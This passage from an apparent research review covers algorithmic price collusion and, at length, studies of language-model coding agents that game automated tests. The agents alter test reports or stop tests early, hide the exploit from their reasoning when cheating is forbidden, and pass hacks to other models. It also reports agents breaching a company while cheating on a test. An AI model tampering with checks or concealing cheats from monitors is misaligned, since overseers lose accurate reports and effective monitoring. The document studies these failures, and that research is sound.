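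*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) casts doubt on whether Calvano's sellers deterred each other from cutting prices. The paper reproduced both the high prices and the apparent punishment of price cuts, then tested the sellers' policies with learning switched off. It concludes that the punishment would deter only cuts that no profit-maximising seller would choose. A better-chosen cut would have been profitable, but the sellers never tried it.

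Sellers can get stuck in this way without any threats. Suppose a Q-learning seller last tried the low price when its rival was also charging it, and recorded a profit of 1. It now earns 3 at the high price, so it doesn't try the low price again, even though undercutting would earn it 4. This fits a result in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). In a simple pricing game, sellers that learned what every price would have earned ended up at competitive prices, while sellers that saw only the profit from the price they had charged ended up charging more. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing software, which estimates demand from a wrong model and then picks the best price, can also push prices up.

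Other objections concern how far the finding extends beyond the simulation:

- **New rivals.** *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work in which collusion gave way to competitive prices when sellers met opponents from outside their training. The high prices may thus be a private convention, like the Hanabi agents' codes.
- **Speed.** Q-learning is slow, partly because it has to fill in a value for every price in every situation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) replies with more advanced algorithms that learned to collude much faster, though only in some runs. In those runs each seller's policy was a best response to the other's, so undercutting would not have paid.
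- **Number of sellers.** Calvano and colleagues report that their result survives changes in the number of sellers. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most studies cover only two, and that both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder with more.

Some evidence comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose where two local rivals had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. Collusion would produce this pattern, but margins alone can't show whether the programs punished price cuts or had stopped trying them.

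Each seller's reward may be just what its owner wants, so the owner would see nothing wrong. The outcome looks like specification gaming to a regulator who relies on competition to keep prices low. Profits are high, customers do badly, and a single controller of both sellers would also charge high prices.

### When rivalry protects the designer

Rivalry keeps agents in check only where their rewards are really opposed and they cannot profit together at the designer's expense. Let $W(\pi)$ be the designer's return from joint policy $\pi$. The danger is a group of agents that can move from $\pi$ to some $\pi'$ with

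$$U_i(\pi') > U_i(\pi) \ \text{for every member } i, \quad \text{and} \quad W(\pi') < W(\pi).$$

The two sellers can collude because their profits are opposed only when they compete for the same customer. PAIRED's generator and antagonist can also collude, because they share one reward. Two players in a zero-sum game can't, because one's gain is the other's loss, but a single agent can still use an exploit to gain at the designer's expense, as the surfing seekers did.

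Training against a deliberate adversary doesn't always help, either. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) considers a cooperative game in which one player trains to minimise the other's reward, in the hope of making the other more robust. Whatever the victim does, the adversary's best policy is to sabotage the game, even though this ruins its own reward in the original task. In the divided kitchen, an adversarial supplier would withhold the onions, so the cook could learn nothing from it about working with a clumsy but willing partner.

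## How gaming passes from one trained agent to others

In the cases so far, the agents that gamed a reward had usually trained on it. In *transmission*, one agent learns to game a reward, and others pick up the behaviour from its messages, its work or copied examples, without having trained on that reward themselves. A team can then start gaming the reward even if all but one of its members behaved well when tested alone.

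### How the first agents learned to cheat

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied how gaming passes between language models that write programs. They trained four small open models on 1,461 hard contest problems and kept 163 for testing. Two of the models were the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the other two were Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The reward depended mainly on whether automated tests reported a pass. Because the testing software had known weaknesses, a program could interfere with it and pass with wrong answers. A stricter checker, which the models never trained on, compared the answers directly and served as the performance function.

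A program counted as a confirmed hack if it contained one of three known exploits, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict check. The researchers inspected 400 such programs by hand and agreed with the label every time. The count leaves out other cheats the Qwen models learned, such as writing the expected answers into the program.

In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the weaknesses. In the other, the models learned about them by first training on about 47,000 synthetic documents about coding tests, and the later instructions didn't mention cheating. All four models learned to use the exploits in both versions, even though the documents called them misaligned behaviour.

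Instructions that forbade cheating delayed it and reduced it modestly. They also changed what some models wrote in their reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B openly described the exploit in 98 per cent of its hacks when the instructions asked for hacks, but in only 0.7 per cent when they forbade them. A monitor reading that model's reasoning would therefore have missed nearly all the forbidden hacks. Gemma still described most of its hacks openly when told not to hack.

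### From one coder to another

Hu and colleagues used two of the models trained on the documents as *sources*. The Qwen source mostly altered the test report, and the Gemma source mostly stopped the tests early. They paired each source with each of fourteen other models, whose weights stayed fixed. Before writing a program, the second model read three, five or ten of the source's programs for other problems, with a note that these programs had passed the team's tests. The table shows how often the second model produced a confirmed hack after reading ten programs.

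| Model reading the programs | Qwen source | Gemma source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Each of the other six | At most 0.6% | At most 0.6% |

The Qwen source's exploit probably spread more because it looked like ordinary testing tools. A low hacking rate can mean that a model was unwilling to cheat or that it couldn't work out how, and it can also be temporary. GPT-5.5 hacked in 24.9 per cent of cases where its first attempt failed and it could revise its program after seeing the error messages.

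In the controls, sources that had only read the documents, or had only trained on the reward, led to hacks in at most 2.1 per cent of programs. An untrained Gemma model told to cheat and to encourage others to do so spread its exploit about as well as the trained one. So the behaviour seems to spread through the hacked programs themselves, and training matters because it produces such programs without anyone asking for them.

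Hu and colleagues also had the source models write plans in plain language for other models to carry out. Llama-3.3-70B had never copied a hack from the Qwen source's programs, but it produced one in 16.0 per cent of problems when that source wrote the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern, producing hacks less often from plans (6.4 per cent) than from programs. Some models apparently pick up an exploit more readily from an example, and others from an instruction. When the planner was honest, no model produced hacks in more than 1.0 per cent of problems.

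### When a hack keeps spreading

A hack may die out once the source leaves. Hu and colleagues tested this with chains of six coders, each of which read programs by the coder before it. Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing programs are hacks, and each coder reads $k$ of them at random. The chance that it sees one hack is then about $kx$. Let $\theta$ be the chance that it hacks after seeing one, and $u$ the chance that it passes without a hack after seeing none. Among the next coder's passing programs, the share of hacks is about

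$$\frac{k\theta}{u}\,x = \mathcal{R}x.$$

A rare hack spreads if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, a coder that passes 80 per cent of problems without cheating has $\mathcal{R} = 0.625$. On harder problems, where it passes only 25 per cent without cheating, $\mathcal{R} = 2$. The coder is no more likely to cheat on the harder problems, but hacks make up a larger share of the passing programs because fewer honest programs pass.

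For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimate was 3.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked program included comments justifying the exploit, and below 1 when it didn't. Along the chains, such comments became more common and more persuasive. In a chain that began with the Gemma source, the sixth coder's programs led Qwen3-235B to hack 87.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent for the source's own programs.

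The formula also predicted that adding correct programs to the pool would work as a remedy, with hacks starting to die out once correct programs made up about 53 per cent of the candidates. In the experiment, hacks persisted when that share was 36 per cent and declined when it was 53 or 69 per cent.

A reviewer can have the same effect by rejecting hacks. To do so, it must accept hacks at less than $1/\mathcal{R}$ times the rate at which it accepts other passing programs, or 29 per cent of that rate when $\mathcal{R} = 3.40$. The reviewing models blocked most hacks, but most of these models accepted more hacks when told that the tests had passed, and even the strictest rejected some correct programs. Several coordinating models also gave more work to the hacking source than to its honest counterpart, because the hacking source had a better record of passing tests. This would expose the rest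 of the team to more hacked programs.

### Does approval make a cheat spread?

In these experiments, the models always saw the source's programs labeled as passing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied that label. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agent to stop and report the problem. Most of Vaid's experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna with fixed weights.

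Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, 96 per cent copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 per cent did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Approval therefore makes agents more likely to copy a cheat, though they can still learn the method from a rejected one. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

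A warning from an honest teammate worked best if the cheat had not yet been approved. Among warned agents, 20 per cent cheated when the record carried no label, and 82 per cent did when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

Other results limit how far this generalises. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In Hu's experiments, an earlier Claude model copied often and GPT-5.5 rarely did, so neither study supports a general ranking of developers. Vaid also placed one cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 against 32 per cent), but the difference nearly vanished when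 a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

### Shared faults without transmission

In Vaid's live teams, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Agents built on the same model share its training, so if that training rewarded a loophole, each agent may exploit it independently.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how similarly copies of an agent can behave. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their branch of a software project. In another, agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Neither case involved a known flaw in a training reward, but both show how a whole group can fail when its agents make the same poor choice.

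Shared blind spots weaken checks between agents. If a coder cheats on 10 per cent of tasks and an independent reviewer misses 10 per cent of those cheats, 1 per cent of tasks contain an undetected cheat. The figure rises to 10 per cent if the reviewer shares the coder's blind spot and misses every cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that correlated failures can make strong reward-seeking dangerous even when it appears only in some contexts.

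Shared training can also spread an exploit from one agent to the others. All the agents in the organisations of Zarov and colleagues share one model, so if one specialist found an exploit that raised the group's reward, the next update would make it more likely in every role. Exploits can also pass to a later model through its training examples. *Countdown-Code* reports that models trained on another model's output can learn reward hacking when as little as 1 per cent of the examples contain it.

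When agents with separate weights learn together, one might also copy another's exploit, earn reward for it and so learn to repeat it after the original example has gone. Hu's experiments don't measure this effect, because none of the models that read the sources' programs was learning. Social dilemmas can also lead to a bad group outcome with no exploit to copy, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found such outcomes in language models after ordinary multi-agent training.

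Testing the agents separately helps distinguish these routes. If each copy still cheats without access to the others' work, shared training is the likely cause, and removing one bad example won't help. If the cheating stops, it depended on contact between the agents. But testing copies alone can miss faults that arise only in groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, depending on the size of the group.

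### Giving up a score for the group

Researchers have measured the spread of exploits among coding agents, but the main explanations for a related behavior, agents helping others at the expense of their own score, are still conjectures. Debate over this behavior began after a July 2026 incident described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), in which OpenAI agents cheating on a cybersecurity test breached the company Hugging Face, and some reportedly gave up their own chance of scoring to help the others.

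One explanation is that the agents were trained on pooled scores. For example, five agents might each have a 30 per cent chance of solving their own task. If one abandons its task to test an idea that raises the others' chances to 50 per cent, the expected total rises from 1.5 solved tasks to 2, while the helper's own expected score falls from 0.3 to 0. Training on the total would reinforce this behaviour, which training on individual scores would discourage. The agents might then keep helping in a test that scores each of them separately. That would be closer to goal misgeneralisation than to gaming, because the helper scores badly under the test's rule.

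The main rival explanation does not require pooled scores. Many systems have a coordinating agent that assigns work to helpers. The explanation assumes that training rewarded the helpers for the coordinator's success. They may then have learned simply to follow instructions in the messages they encounter, so they would obey another agent's request for a sacrifice without working out whether the group gains.

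*When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that messages may have spread a group identity, and a reader's comment there proposes reciprocity instead. Agents may also cooperate because they expect copies of themselves to make the same choice. These explanations can operate together, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | When an agent should give up its score |
|---|---|
| Training on pooled scores | When the group gains more than the agent loses, even if nobody asks |
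| Following instructions | When another agent asks, even if the group gains little |
| Group identity | After reading messages that treat the agents as one group |
| Reciprocity | When it expects help in return |
| Reasoning about copies | When it believes its partners run the same model |

Existing experiments are relevant to parts of the table. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that telling models they were playing against themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated in a simple game. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) attributes apparent group identity in its game mainly to agents conforming to behaviour they have observed, including with strangers who have the same group label.

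Zarov and colleagues provide the closest evidence from a system known to have been trained on a group reward. They tested their model at intervals over 200 training steps. In one scenario, eight agents would run out of air unless two left and died. Some agents sacrificed themselves at every stage. Needless deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200, but in two of the 30 final runs too few left and everyone died. In another game, agents could contribute to a common fund. They contributed about half of what they had at step 50, 81 per cent at step 100, 31 per cent at step 150 and about half at step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout.

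Training on a group reward therefore did not make these agents steadily more willing to sacrifice. However, the evidence is indirect, because the losses were part of a story or a game, and each organisation had trained on a joint task rather than on separate tasks with pooled scores. There was also no matching model trained on individual scores.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one on individual scores and the other on the total score, and then score both individually. To show whether the agents respond to the benefit to the group or to being asked, the test would vary the two separately. The partners should follow a script because, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out, agents that respond to the stakes can behave just like agents that follow a fixed rule when the group contains only copies.
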